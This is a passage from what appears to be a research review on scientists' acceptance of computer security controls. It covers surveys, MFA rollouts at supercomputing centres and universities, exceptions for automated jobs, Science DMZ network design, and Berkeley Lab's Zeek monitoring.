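The facilities also took physical safety extremely seriously, with strict procedures wherever equipment could injure someone. People who follow those procedures evidently don't object to rules as such. Most of these facilities employed a safety specialist, but almost none had anyone whose job was to look for the dangers of outdated controllers, which are harder to see than the danger of a moving telescope.

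### Surveys since 2020

There appears to be no newer survey of working scientists in general about which computing controls they use, which they avoid and why. Later surveys cover related groups or subjects.

The largest survey is Dutch. The consultancy BDO questioned 6,391 employees of 27 education and research institutions for SURF, their joint IT organisation, and reported the results in *Sectorrapport Security en privacy awareness 2024* (2024). Knowledge had improved, but most institutions still fell short of BDO's minimum target. According to Erasmus Magazine's *Cybersecurity*, almost everyone considered information security important, but only 67 per cent said they paid attention to it. University staff considered themselves fairly capable but rated their motivation lower. One respondent found the extra screens, forms and devices tiring and the rules unworkable, while others wanted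 stricter enforcement.

The Dutch respondents also wanted their employers to provide VPN connections and password managers, and to state clearly which software they could use. Their wish for password managers is a reason not to generalise from the American interviews, in which some developers distrusted such tools. But the published Dutch results mix researchers with teachers and support staff, so the 67 per cent can't be taken as a figure for scientists.

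*Characterizing the Security Culture of the Research Software Engineering Community* (2025) reports a survey of 104 research software engineers, the people who build scientific programs, in the United States and Germany. Armstrong, Carver and colleagues (2026) published a journal version. The team repeated an earlier survey of open-source programmers to compare the two groups, and added short scenarios to find out what research software engineers know and think about threat modelling. An astronomer who only runs scientific programs may have quite different experiences.

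"Research security" can also refer to national security concerns about international collaboration. Times Higher Education's *Academics' time increasingly taken up with research security* (2024) covered a survey on this kind of security, in which 58 per cent of 380 academics and university staff expected to spend more time on the subject in five years. A physicist could spend days on such checks without any change to the rules for logging in to a computer.

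### Four causes behind "resistance"

The surveys and interviews suggest four reasons why a scientist might not use a control: she disagrees about the risk, she lacks time or money, she lacks the skill, or she objects to the control itself. Security staff may call any of these resistance, but the remedy depends on the reason. A free tool won't persuade someone who thinks nobody would attack her, and a team with no staff to spare can't act on a talk about hackers.

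Respondents to the 2020 survey disagreed about the risk. One could not imagine "anyone wanting to actively try to corrupt our data". In the software interviews, some teams believed they already had everything they needed to write secure code, and the interviewers suspected they believed this because nothing bad had happened so far. At the major facilities, some people assumed a device was too unimportant to attack.

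Such doubts do not always come from ignorance. Christopherson spent part of a Trusted CI fellowship looking for evidence of attacks on research organisations outside health care, as she describes in *Science and Security* (2021). She found little and asked Welch, who could locate only two publications. She still concluded that security matters in science, but a sceptical scientist who made the same search would have kept most of their doubts.

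The server manager quoted in the 2020 survey objected more specifically that controls aimed at protecting data addressed the wrong threat, because attackers would rather use a machine to make money than alter its data. Adams and colleagues reply that an intruder who takes over a machine for any purpose can also tamper with what is on it. Both are right, and they could agree on controls that keep intruders out while still disagreeing about extra checks on the data.

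Sometimes security staff share the scientists' view of a risk. Matthew Kwiatkowski, head of information security at Fermilab, the US particle physics laboratory, gave an example in Help Net Security's *When open science meets real-world cybersecurity* (2026). Fermilab doesn't encrypt large stores of data that it has already approved for public release, because encryption would mainly protect against disk theft and the data is public anyway. About once a month, a member of the public reports these files to the laboratory as a leak.

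Lack of time or money is the best supported of the four causes, since the survey and both sets of interviews found it. It can stop people who are already persuaded, such as the respondent whose organisation lacked the staff for policies it wanted. In *Enhancing Cyber Hygiene in Research*, Sussman (2024) draws on her experience at the University of Southern Maine to report that universities can occasionally find money for security equipment but struggle to pay for the people to run it. Her account comes from one university and gives no figures, but it agrees with what the four NSF facilities said they needed.

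Practitioners disagree about how much security has to hinder a project. Kwiatkowski says that when scientists involve security staff very early, the result is still good science, with "almost no measurable negative impacts or costs". In Help Net Security's *Creative cybersecurity strategies for resource-constrained institutions* (2025), Dennis Pickett, his counterpart at the research institute RTI International, says the belief that security slows work "didn't arise without reason", because added controls can delay development. Both describe their own organisations and give no measurements.

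The two accounts may fit different projects. A particle detector takes years to plan, which leaves time to invite a security specialist. A program that began as one student's script never had a planning stage, and it may have thousands of users before anyone thinks about its security. By then it is too late to follow Kwiatkowski's advice, and the project is more likely to face the delays Pickett describes.

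People who lack security skills can seem indifferent to security. Developers on several software projects wanted to use tools that scan code for flaws, but struggled to choose one and run it well. These tools raise many false alarms, and some give different results depending on whether they scan the online repository or a copy on the developer's machine. Training could help, but commercial courses cost several thousand dollars for a few days, and developers had trouble finding any that matched their needs. Skills were also scarce at the major facilities, where the interviewers found nobody who would call themselves an expert in operational technology security.

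Beyer describes her recommendations to research teams as low-effort, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain all the poor scores in her results. Some teams probably don't know about the practices she recommends, and others probably know but have put them off. A survey of the same repositories' owners could distinguish the two groups.

People object to the control itself when they accept the risk and have the means to act, but still think the measure is wrong. For example, the developers who distrusted password managers argued that storing all passwords in one place gives attackers a single target. Staff whose instruments fall under rules written for office computers may have an equally sound objection. Pickett responds by finding out what people are trying to do and offering a secure tool that does it. If a team wants to edit sensitive files with outside partners on a free cloud service,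 his staff look for an approved platform with the same functions.

Objections of this kind are the least common in the records, but nobody has measured how common they are among scientists. Security advisers conducted the interviews, and a researcher who shares passwords or avoids a login rule has little reason to tell them. Even the frankest statement, from the project that would rather not use two-factor login, has no recorded reason. Its developers may have thought an attack unlikely, had automated jobs that the second factor would break, or disliked having to use their phones to log in.

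## Do scientists accept multi-factor authentication?

MFA is probably the best documented of the controls scientists encounter in their daily work. Universities and supercomputing centres have required it of many thousands of people, and some have published login records, survey results or accounts of how they introduced it. Most of the people in these records tolerate MFA, and few want it removed. They complain about repeated prompts, depending on a phone, and automated programs that can't supply a second proof of identity. But many of them were students or university staff who never use a supercomputer, and almost all had to use MFA.

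### A login by a person and a login by a program

The National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), a supercomputing centre at Berkeley Lab, began to require MFA in January 2019. *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)*, NERSC's online guide, explains the process to users. A new user first links a phone app to her account by scanning a QR code that contains a secret. The app combines this secret with the time on the phone's clock to calculate a six-digit code, which changes every 30 seconds. NERSC can calculate the same code, so the phone needs no signal. After that, each login has three steps.

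1. The scientist opens an SSH connection from her laptop, and the supercomputer prompts her for a password and a code.
2. She reads the code from her phone and types it directly after her password, as one string.
3. The supercomputer checks both and lets her in. Each code works only once, so an intruder who records what she typed can't use it again.

Many universities use a push notification instead. Once the server accepts the password, a commercial service such as Duo sends a prompt to the phone of the user, who taps "Approve".

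Both methods require someone to be holding a phone. ATLAS and CMS, the two general-purpose experiments at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, process their data at more than 150 universities and laboratories and also use supercomputers. *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (Barreiro Megino, Bryant and colleagues, 2022) describes how the experiments send work to these supercomputers. In one arrangement that CMS uses, a service outside the supercomputer logs in over SSH and places "pilot" jobs in the queue. When a pilot starts, it runs whatever calculations CMS has waiting.

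Suppose this service connects at three in the morning to a supercomputer that requires a six-digit code as well as an SSH key. The service has the key but no phone to get the code from, and the physicist responsible for it is asleep, so the connection times out and no pilots join the queue. Because the experiments run jobs all year round, somebody would have to be on call day and night to type codes.

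The physicist could store the secret in the program so that it can calculate the codes. But an intruder who copied the program's files would then get both the key and the secret, so the second factor would add very little protection.

### Eight seconds, measured on students

The most recent measurements come from a computing cluster at the University of California, Irvine. *DuoLungo* (Prapty and Tsudik, 2026) analysed login records from August 2024 to April 2025 for about 2,559 people who used Duo's push notifications. For 16,851 successful logins, it could measure the time between the server accepting the password and Duo confirming the approval. The median was 6.9 seconds and the mean 9.3. Leaving out the slowest 5 per cent lowered the mean to 7.8 seconds, which the paper uses as its main figure. Graduate students were slower than undergraduates, at 8.6 seconds. The records don't show how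 much of the delay came from people looking for their phones and how much from the network.

Among logins with a correct password, 4.35 per cent failed at the Duo stage. In 85 per cent of these failures, the prompt expired after a minute without an answer. MFA did not cause another 8 per cent, in which the accounts were disabled or had no permission to use the cluster.

Prapty and Tsudik also invited 800 randomly chosen users to answer a survey, and 57 (7 per cent) did so. Respondents gave Duo a score of 70 out of 100 on a standard ten-question usability scale, which counts as "good". Of these respondents, 42 were content with the prompt or found it only somewhat inconvenient, 11 disliked it but thought it necessary, and 4 wanted it removed. Duo had at some point prevented 25 respondents from logging in, usually because they didn't have their phone with them.

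Most respondents called Duo both easy and annoying, and the length of the delay did not explain the annoyance. Those who strongly agreed that it was annoying had waited 7.3 seconds on average and those who strongly disagreed had waited 8.0, a difference that was not statistically significant. A faster prompt might therefore do little to reduce the annoyance. Prapty and Tsudik describe repeated prompts as a common complaint, but few people responded, so this is based on a small number of comments. Duo can remember a device so that its user sees fewer prompts, but the school had not turned that option on.

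Over 98 per cent of the people in the login records were students, mostly undergraduates in computing subjects, and only nine were faculty members. The people in the records used a shared Linux cluster, which makes them more relevant than people logging in to email, but many used it because a course required it. The typical survey respondent got a Duo prompt once or twice a day. Someone who moves files between three supercomputers gets far more, and may also have programs running overnight.

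### The daily cost at 3 and at 40 logins

The Irvine figures allow a rough estimate of how long heavier users wait. At 7.82 seconds per approval, a scientist who logs in three times a day waits 23 seconds a day, and one who logs in 40 times waits 5 minutes and 13 seconds. The second scientist logs in so often because she keeps several sessions open and copies files back and forth, and each copy opens a new connection. If one approval lasts all day, each of them waits about 8 seconds. The last column of the table assumes that 3.7 per cent of prompts expire unanswered, as they did at Irvine.

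| Daily pattern | Waiting per day | Waiting in 220 working days | Expired prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 logins, each approved | 23 seconds | 1 hour 26 minutes | 1 every 9 days |
| 40 logins, each approved | 5 minutes 13 seconds | 19 hours 7 minutes | 3 every 2 days |
| 3 or 40 logins, one approval | 8 seconds | 29 minutes | 1 every 27 days |

Losing five minutes a day is tolerable, but the expired prompts may matter more. A person who fails to log in three times every two days will notice, particularly if she is in the middle of something. The estimate also leaves out the slowest logins and the effort of returning to a task after an interruption, so the burden of 40 logins a day is probably greater. But someone who gets that many prompts may keep her phone beside the keyboard and answer faster than a student does.

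NERSC built a tool called sshproxy that gives its users roughly the arrangement in the bottom row of the table. A scientist runs it in the morning and enters her password and code once. It gives her an SSH key that lasts 24 hours by default, and until the key expires she can log in and copy files without further prompts. In *Using sshproxy*, a training session for NERSC's users, Yang (2019) called entering a password and code for every new session "tedious".

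The convenience reduces the protection somewhat. Singer (2019) noted in *SSHProxy*, a set of slides for the same users, that these temporary keys are unencrypted, so an intruder who copies one from a user's laptop can log in as that user for the rest of the day. A temporary key is still much safer than an ordinary key without a passphrase, which would work until someone noticed the theft and removed the key.

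### The first university rollouts

Earlier studies examined how people responded when MFA was new to them. Tetlay, Treharne and colleagues (2020), in *Lessons Learnt from a 2FA roll out within a higher education organisation*, summarise two from the United States. At Carnegie Mellon University, Colnago and colleagues (2018) surveyed staff and students before and after MFA was introduced. People expected it to be inconvenient and to slow their logins, but afterwards they tended to find it easy. MFA was compulsory for staff, but only 75 per cent of them had enrolled by the deadline. Half the students had enrolled by then, although it was optional for those who did not use the university's payroll system.

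Abbott and Patil (2020) combined surveys with login records at a US university that introduced MFA in phases. MFA made little difference to people's experience while it protected only systems with sensitive information. Their experience changed when the university required it for every system, and Prapty and Tsudik describe the change as a significant fall in acceptance. People now got more prompts, and many of the prompts were for systems that they may not have thought worth the trouble. A scientist who objects to MFA on a machine full of public telescope images could therefore be objecting to the number of prompts or to using MFA for public data.

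Tetlay and colleagues studied their own institution, the University of Surrey in England, which introduced MFA for 19,500 people in 2019 and 2020. They received 226 usable survey responses from volunteers, of whom 125 were students (0.8 per cent of all students) and 101 were staff (3.2 per cent of all staff). Of these respondents, 57 per cent found MFA annoying, 34 per cent found it easy and 10 per cent found it difficult. Two-thirds used an option that remembered their device for 14 days, so many must have found MFA annoying even though they seldom had to use it. Some complained that they couldn't predict the next prompt, and others that they depended so heavily on a phone.

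In the survey, 36 per cent of respondents were unhappy about putting a work app on their own phone, but only two or three people had raised this with the university's IT staff. People who dislike a control often put up with it without telling IT, so Bath's count of one troubled user may also understate the discontent there.

Surrey made MFA optional for staff at first, then compulsory when voluntary uptake slowed. The scientific software projects that Trusted CI interviewed behaved similarly. Apparently, people who will tolerate MFA often won't adopt it on their own. At Irvine, 40 of the 57 respondents said that using Duo hadn't led them to adopt MFA for other accounts, but some of them probably already had it there.

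Multi-factor authentication caused annoyance at Surrey, but it also appears to have improved security. By the end of the staff rollout, support requests about accounts breached through phishing were 76 per cent lower than before it began. There was no comparison group, and other defences may have improved in the same period, but a fall of that size is hard to attribute entirely to chance.

Surrey's experience is weaker evidence about research computing, because the university left the hardest cases until last. The early phases of its rollout didn't include Linux users, and in July 2020 it was still making exceptions for some specialist Linux users and for specific research areas. Tetlay and colleagues concluded that a pilot should have included these groups from the start.

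MFA has since become ordinary in universities. Lewis reports in *Results from the 2023 NET+ Multi-Factor Authentication Community Survey* that 40 per cent of responding institutions required it for every application that uses an institutional login, up from 5 per cent in 2020. Scientists who have to use MFA on a supercomputer today have probably used it for email for years, so they may react more mildly than those at Carnegie Mellon and Surrey did.

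### What supercomputer users told NERSC

NERSC has the most relevant evidence because it surveys people who use a supercomputer. It introduced MFA gradually. NERSC's *Multi-factor Authentication* (2018), a slide deck from that January, describes MFA as optional and easy for users to turn off, and lists single sign-on and support for automated programs as future work. A year later, MFA became compulsory for most users.

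NERSC introduced the MFA requirement while its annual survey was open, from 12 December 2018 to 11 February 2019. According to NERSC's *2018 User Survey Results*, 577 people responded, 8.3 per cent of active users, and their projects accounted for 57 per cent of the computing time. Average satisfaction fell from 6.38 to 6.22 on a seven-point scale. NERSC associated five themes in the comments with lower satisfaction, including the MFA requirement, but could not say how much MFA had affected the scores. Long waits for jobs to start and a shortage of computing time bothered users more, and made up over a third of the suggestions for improvement.

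The published comments about MFA are mild. One user wrote that "sshproxy makes MFA much less painful", and another that MFA was a pain but not enough to hurt their work. NERSC chose these comments for a section about users who recognised its efforts, so it may have left out angrier ones.

NERSC's *2019 User Survey Results* reported that dissatisfaction with MFA was "greatly reduced" from the year before, and that respondents frequently mentioned its ease of use as something the centre did well. The survey received 824 responses, from 12.1 per cent of active users. NERSC gave no count of the comments about MFA in either year.

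Sshproxy already existed when MFA became compulsory, and a user praised it in the first of the two surveys, so its introduction does not explain this improvement. More people may have learned to use it during the year. They may also have got used to MFA, as people at Carnegie Mellon did.

The users who disliked MFA most could have left between the surveys. The number of active users fell by only 2.5 per cent, from 6,964 to 6,792, and NERSC had also started to check identities more strictly and to make all users renew their details, which may explain part of the fall. However, new users could have replaced some who gave up, so the total may understate how many left.

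NERSC's staff also wrote an account of the rollout, *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure*. They considered the rollout a success and found the harder challenges "largely social rather than technical". They credited sshproxy with reducing the burden on users and staff.

The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), at the University of Texas at Austin, had introduced MFA earlier. In a presentation on its security, TACC (2016) used the working assumption that about 5 per cent of its more than 10,000 user accounts, or at least 500, were compromised at any time, usually because of something their owners had done elsewhere. TACC found that the commercial MFA products it looked at were too expensive, so it wrote its own phone apps. It gave users codes by app or text message for free and sold hardware tokens for a modest fee.

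*Securing HPC* (Proctor, Storm and colleagues, 2017) describes how TACC then brought MFA to its production systems in phases, with software customised for its researchers' needs. TACC now requires users outside the United States to use an app instead of text messages. These documents cover design and cost, so they are weak evidence of what TACC's users thought.

Other centres have followed. ACCESS, the NSF programme that allocates supercomputer time, has a guide for researchers called *Multi-Factor Authentication (MFA)*, which lists the San Diego Supercomputer Center among the centres that use MFA on their machines or plan to.

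### Ways to let programs in

MFA policies that require a human response are a problem for automated work, however little time the response takes. Barreiro Megino and colleagues write that these policies make automation "extremely difficult", and they ask supercomputing centres to accept a different second factor that a program can supply.

Some centres have agreed to a compromise. The experiments' job-submission service logs in with an SSH key, and the supercomputer accepts that key only from a few listed internet addresses that belong to the service. A thief therefore cannot use a stolen key from his own computer. Barreiro Megino and colleagues count the address as a second factor, but it is weaker than a code on a phone, because an intruder who takes over the machine running the service has both the key and the right address.

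Other centres limit the program's access differently. Each of KIT's command keys, for example, allows only one approved command. Singer told NERSC's users that they could request keys that last longer than a day, such as a week, and that permission to request these keys typically expires after a year. NERSC still reviews every request. At TACC, according to UT Austin's *About TACC Two-Factor Authentication (2FA)*, two common systems for moving research data need no second factor. For other automated work, a project can use a special shared account or reverse its workflow, presumably so that a program inside the supercomputer collects the work and nothing has to log in from outside.

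These arrangements reduce different risks. A list of allowed addresses helps prevent a stolen key from being used elsewhere, a single approved command limits the damage an intruder can do, and an expiry date limits how long the intruder has access. A centre could combine all three for a program whose behaviour never changes. This would suit an astronomer's nightly script that only fetches results, but it would suit ATLAS and CMS less well because their pilot jobs run whatever work is waiting.

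The centres that agreed to the compromise were mostly "user facilities" such as NERSC, which serve a broad range of research. The "leadership" facilities, which reserve the largest machines for the largest calculations, were less willing. MFA is only one reason ATLAS and CMS make little use of those machines. Many of these machines depend on graphics processors that the experiments' software can't yet use well, and CMS's usual method also needs internet connections that they don't provide. Nobody has estimated how much of the experiments' computing would move to them if MFA were no longer an obstacle.

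Barreiro Megino and colleagues build the systems that need access, so they would benefit from looser rules. But their difficulty results from how MFA is designed, and the British research software engineers who met in May 2020 had independently predicted it.

### Logging in through the home institution

A scientist with accounts at four centres may have four passwords and four entries in her authenticator app. Federated login lets her use her university account for all of them. In *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication*, Prout, Arcand and colleagues (2019) describe how they set it up for a supercomputer that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shares with other universities.

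The user opens the supercomputer's web portal and selects her university. The portal sends her browser to the university's login page, where she enters her usual password and, if her university requires it, approves the usual prompt on her phone. The university sends back a digitally signed message that identifies her, and the portal matches it to her account on the supercomputer. She can then start work in the browser, or upload a public SSH key so that she can log in from a terminal. Previously, she had to email the key to the support team.

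When a scientist logs in to a supercomputer with her university account, the supercomputer's staff no longer have to reset her password, and her access ends when she leaves the university and loses that account. The staff also get the university's MFA at no cost, but its strength depends on the university. MIT required a Duo approval for every such login, while some other universities made MFA optional. Prout and colleagues had not made MFA compulsory on their own system, and they expected that they would always exempt some temporary accounts for classes.

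The main obstacle was that many university login services, to protect privacy, did not identify the user and confirmed only that the person was a valid member of the institution. A supercomputer needs the user's identity to open the right person's files. About a third of the login services in InCommon, the US federation for research and education, automatically released the necessary details to approved research systems. Prout and colleagues had to contact the others one by one, though each case took no more than a few days.

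One paper reports that 93 per cent of active users were enrolled and that there had been "only positive feedback". Neither is strong evidence of acceptance. Federated login was enabled on every new account, so a large share of the enrolled users had not chosen it, and the paper mentions no survey that might have collected complaints.

A pilot of federated login at NERSC offers better evidence, because joining was voluntary. *The LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (2022) states that more than 300 NERSC users from Berkeley Lab, in astronomy, genomics and several other fields, signed up in the first six weeks. The figure would be more informative with the number of people eligible, and it shows that users like having fewer passwords rather than that they like MFA.

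The pilot also showed how federated login can make prompts more frequent. If a user's home institution did not confirm that she had used MFA, NERSC asked for its own code, and the software did not limit how often this could happen. The staff wanted to return to the one prompt a day that users "have grown accustomed to".

### Is it the second factor or the repetition?

Few of the people in these studies rejected the second factor itself. Only 4 of the 57 respondents at Irvine wanted to get rid of it, and at NERSC the complaints faded while the requirement stayed in force. After a year of compulsory use, scientists praised how well it worked, which would be unlikely if they objected to a second proof of identity in principle.

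Repeated prompts are a plausible cause of users' annoyance with MFA, but the evidence is weaker than NERSC's investment in sshproxy, a tool for avoiding them, might suggest. Users at both Irvine and Surrey complained about repeated prompts, and one user in NERSC's survey said that sshproxy made MFA much less painful. But more than half of Surrey's respondents were annoyed by a system that could remember their devices for two weeks, and NERSC's users became happier without any known reduction in the number of prompts. Unpredictable prompts, dependence on a phone and unfamiliarity may each explain as much of the annoyance as frequency does.

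A supercomputing centre could settle fairly cheaply whether asking for codes less often makes scientists more accepting of multi-factor authentication. It could give a random half of its users a 24-hour login and the other half an eight-hour one, then compare their complaints, their failed logins and the number who stop using the machine. KIT asks for a code up to once an hour and NERSC about once a day, so giving users at both the same survey would also help, although they may differ in other ways. Until then, a login that lasts all day is a sensible choice for a centre whose users log in often, because it saves time and reduces failed prompts even if it changes nobody's opinion.

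The evidence on automation is stronger. People can tolerate an MFA prompt, but an unattended program can't answer one and stops working. TACC, NERSC, KIT and the centres that work with ATLAS and CMS all ended up making special arrangements for programs. Whether scientists run unattended jobs therefore probably predicts their objections to MFA better than their general attitude to security does. None of the surveys included a question about this, so the prediction is based on how the systems work and what operators did.

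These studies also provide little evidence about evasion. None of them examined whether people approve prompts for a colleague, as the imagined astronomer did for her collaborator in Chile. Surrey discovered a similar practice by accident when it made MFA compulsory. The personal assistants of some senior executives could no longer log in to their employers' email, and the university had to find them another way to do their jobs. NERSC openly supports shared work with collaboration accounts that several people can use. Each person gets a key to the shared account by entering their own password and code, so nobody needs a colleague to approve a login.

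## Can protection be built so that scientists hardly notice it?

Multi-factor authentication always requires the user to do something, even if only once a day. Other controls work inside the network or operating system, so scientists have nothing to type or approve. If such a control protects scientists without slowing their work, they have no reason to evade it, whatever they think of security. Engineers at Berkeley Lab and MIT have built systems like this and published many details of how they perform, but hardly anything on how scientists responded to them.

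### Why an office firewall slows a long transfer

Most scientific transfers use TCP (Transmission Control Protocol), which also carries email and web pages. The sending computer divides the data into packets, and the receiving computer acknowledges those that arrive. When a packet goes missing, the sender resends it and slows down, because a lost packet on the ordinary internet often means the line is overcrowded. The sender then speeds up again gradually.

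A firewall can lose packets even when the line is nearly empty, as Dart, Rotman and colleagues (2013) explain in *The Science DMZ*. A computer sends a large file in bursts, each close to the top speed of its network card. Many firewalls share their traffic among several slower processors, which works well for thousands of small connections. But a burst from one fast computer can arrive faster than a single processor can handle it, so the waiting packets go into a memory buffer. This buffer is often small because business traffic rarely needs more. Once it is full, the firewall drops the rest of the burst.

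A formula known as the Mathis equation gives the highest rate that loss-sensitive TCP can sustain:

rate ≤ (MSS / RTT) × (C / √p)

- MSS, the maximum segment size, is the amount of data in one packet.
- RTT, the round-trip time, is how long a packet takes to reach the other end and its acknowledgement to return.
- p is the fraction of packets lost.
- C is a constant close to 1, whose exact value depends on details such as how often the receiver sends acknowledgements. Dart and colleagues use 1.

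As an example of a realistic loss rate, they describe a 2012 fault on ESnet, the research network that Berkeley Lab runs for the US Department of Energy. A failing router component was dropping one packet in 22,000. The router's own error reports did not show the problem, and the lost packets amounted to only 450 kilobits per second on a line that carried 10 gigabits per second.

Suppose the astronomer's packets each carry 1,460 bytes, and the round trip to the supercomputer takes 50 milliseconds.

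1. A segment of 1,460 bytes is 11,680 bits. Dividing by 0.05 seconds gives 233,600 bits per second.
2. The square root of 22,000 is about 148, so the second part of the formula is also about 148.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 35 megabits per second (Mbit/s).

At that rate, a terabyte takes 64 hours to transfer, compared with 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second (Gbit/s). Her ten terabytes of images would take almost four weeks. The second, third and fourth rows of the table each differ from the first in one condition.

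| Conditions | Highest rate | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460-byte segments, 50 ms round trip, one packet lost in 22,000 | 35 Mbit/s | 64 hours |
| 8,960-byte segments | 213 Mbit/s | 10.5 hours |
| 16 streams at once, each with the same loss rate | 554 Mbit/s | 4 hours |
| 1 ms round trip | 1.7 Gbit/s | 77 minutes |
| No loss, on a 10 Gbit/s line | 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |

The fourth row shows why campus staff may not believe a scientist who complains. Someone testing the same firewall from a nearby building over a 1 Gbit/s desktop connection would find nothing wrong. Over the longer distance, a single stream could fill the 10 Gbit/s line only if it lost fewer than one packet in 1.8 billion, or about one per 2.7 terabytes.

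### What newer versions of TCP change

The formula applies to versions of TCP that treat every loss as a sign of congestion. In 2016 Google released BBR, which instead estimates the capacity of the line and paces its packets to match. *Exploring the BBRv2 Congestion Control Algorithm for use on Data Transfer Nodes* (Tierney, Dart and colleagues, 2021) compared BBR's second version with CUBIC, a widely used loss-sensitive method. With one packet lost in 100,000 and a round trip of 80 milliseconds, a single BBR stream ran at close to line speed, while CUBIC slowed considerably. Many scientific transfer tools already split a file into parallel streams. With 16 streams, the two methods performed about equally at that loss rate, but BBR was well ahead when losses were ten or a hundred times higher.

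Some of BBR's advantage came from taking bandwidth from competing CUBIC streams. When BBR and CUBIC streams shared a line through a switch with an 8-megabyte buffer, the BBR streams got 8.3 Gbit/s and the CUBIC streams got 0.4 Gbit/s. When all the streams used the same method, the total was 8.85 Gbit/s with either method, whatever the buffer size.

A sender that used BBR could therefore do far better than 35 Mbit/s in the astronomer's example. ESnet's *BBR TCP* says that tenfold improvements are common on some paths, but that BBR is no substitute for good network design. BBR cannot help if the firewall's processor is too slow for the stream. *Reexamining Paradigms of End-to-End Data Movement* (2025) goes further in questioning the usual advice and re-examines six common engineering assumptions, including the impact of packet loss.

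### A separate route for large transfers

A Science DMZ gives large data transfers their own route around the office firewall. The campus installs a dedicated computer, called a data transfer node, near where its network connects to outside networks. The node runs only transfer programs, with no email program, document editor or media player, so an attacker has fewer ways in.

A router protects the node with an access control list, a set of rules naming which outside addresses may connect and which ports (numbered channels) they may use. The router applies these rules in the same hardware that forwards packets, so they barely slow the traffic. Dart and colleagues argue that a firewall would add very little here, because its administrator would ask for the same addresses and port numbers, then set the firewall to let the traffic through without deeper inspection.

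ESnet's *Best Practices for Science DMZ Security* (2025) recommends further measures, which a campus should choose according to the risk to its data. They include software that looks for intrusions on the network and on the node, a central store of logs, and records of which computers exchanged data and how much. Engineers also install perfSONAR, a set of programs that constantly tests the route for lost packets. Although scientists should hardly notice the design, Zurawski (2026), in training slides from ESnet, lists engagement with the scientists who use it as the fourth of four required components.

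Michael Sinatra of ESnet has rejected the idea that the Science DMZ exists "to get around or avoid firewalls and other security controls", according to CENIC, California's research and education network. He had met people who believed that any network without a firewall was a Science DMZ. Such a network would have a Science DMZ's speed but not its restricted software, access list or monitoring.

The US weather agency NOAA wanted to copy 170 terabytes of past forecasts from NERSC to Boulder, Colorado. Through a server behind NOAA's firewall, the data arrived at 1 to 2 megabytes per second, a rate at which the full transfer would have taken three to five years. The team then set up a data transfer node on a route without the firewall and moved 239.5 gigabytes in just over ten minutes. At that rate, all 170 terabytes would take about five days. The new setup was nearly 200 times faster, which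 is too large a difference to be ordinary variation. However, the team changed the server, the software and the route together, so the firewall may not have caused the entire delay.

Firewalls have improved since then. Zurawski, Kissel and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Data Mobility Through Modern Security Infrastructure*, tested three expensive models at a supercomputing conference in November 2024 by sending data from Chicago to Atlanta over 100 Gbit/s connections. With packets of ordinary size, two firewalls came within 9 per cent of the speed measured without one, and the third had a configuration fault. With the larger packets common on research networks, one firewall caused almost no slowdown, and the other two reduced speeds by between 23 and 65 per cent. The team had mostly used the manufacturers' default settings and ran out of time to find the cause, so it called the results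 inconclusive.

ESnet's *Science DMZ Security* (2025) is more favorable to the same three models than these results are, and acknowledges that all of them can handle a 100 Gbit/s transfer at full speed. It still advises against buying them for this purpose because they can easily cost over $1 million. For a campus that could afford one of these models, the case for a Science DMZ now depends more on price than it did in 2013.

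Not all security offices are persuaded by the Science DMZ. Dart (2025), in *Performant Perimeter Security for HL-LHC*, told a meeting of network engineers that some computing sites for the Large Hadron Collider were under pressure from their own security staff to put everything behind a firewall. He expected the experiments' traffic to reach 400 Gbit/s in 2029 and said that a firewall could not usefully inspect it anyway. His slides were draft arguments to try on security officers, and he asked his audience, "Am I even thinking about this correctly?" The Science DMZ can spare scientists this dispute, and they may not even know about it, but their network engineers may still have to persuade the security staff.

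### Berkeley Lab watches first and blocks afterwards

Berkeley Lab applies a similar approach to its entire network. It has no firewall at the border and relies instead on monitoring, mainly with a program called Zeek. *Network Traffic Analysis* (Sharma, 2023) describes a network with more than 6,000 users and 20,000 devices, most of which the laboratory doesn't manage. People routinely bring their own computers, and guests work as full members of scientific teams.

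Vern Paxson wrote the program in 1995 and named it Bro, after Orwell's Big Brother, as a reminder that monitoring threatens privacy. Berkeley Lab began using it in 1996, according to Zeek's *History*. It works in three stages.

1. A device on the network cable copies the traffic that crosses the border. The original packets continue without waiting, so the monitor does not slow a transfer.
2. Zeek groups the copied packets into events, such as an attempt to connect or a completed connection.
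3. Scripts written by the security staff determine the response to each event, which may be a log entry or an immediate alert.

Zeek needs only the few packets that open and close a connection to determine which computers took part in a transfer, when, for how long and how much data each sent.

Paxson explains this choice in *Bro*. The laboratory did basic, unclassified research, and a break-in usually meant some lost time and perhaps some embarrassment. The laboratory therefore preferred "monitoring over blocking" and did not attempt airtight security. Paxson adds that other sites might have quite different priorities, which matters for anyone who wants to copy the design.

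The laboratory has since added a lot of blocking. By 2006 its monitor could instruct a router to block an address as soon as it detected an attempted intrusion, as Tierney (2006) explained in *Recent Developments with the Bro Network Intrusion Detection System*. Sharma gives figures for what appears to be a typical day: 1.3 billion attempted connections, 280 million successful ones, about 200,000 automatic blocks, 200 alerts to staff and one incident. Berkeley Lab still leaves its network open by default and blocks those who misbehave, whereas an office firewall refuses everything its rules do not allow.

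Most of the blocks affect strangers scanning the network for weaknesses, so scientists seldom notice them. A few scientists do, because each day the laboratory cuts off 3 to 10 of its own computers, mainly for malware infections, and diverts ten or more others to a warning page because their owners haven't fixed a known flaw. Monitoring alone had not been enough, since in 2017 the laboratory introduced two-factor login in response to stolen passwords and phishing.

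Monitoring also cannot prevent the first harm. One Christmas Day, outgoing connections from the laboratory jumped from 69 a second to more than 460,000 within three seconds, apparently because an intruder was using one of its computers to flood a target with traffic. Staff worked out from the records afterwards that someone had planted an SSH key through a database program, logged in with full administrator control and downloaded malicious software. Sharma lists "accept transient compromise" among the laboratory's strategies. That is reasonable if staff can remove the intruder and repair the computer, but much less so if the harm is done once a single file has been copied.

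Encryption limits monitoring further. *Detecting Network Intruders in Real Time* (Paxson, 2003) reported that the great majority of internet traffic was still unencrypted, so a monitor could reassemble entire conversations. With SSH, a network monitor can record addresses, times and volumes but cannot read the commands or files. In 2008, after thefts of SSH credentials, Berkeley Lab gave its supercomputers a modified SSH server that can record activity inside a session.

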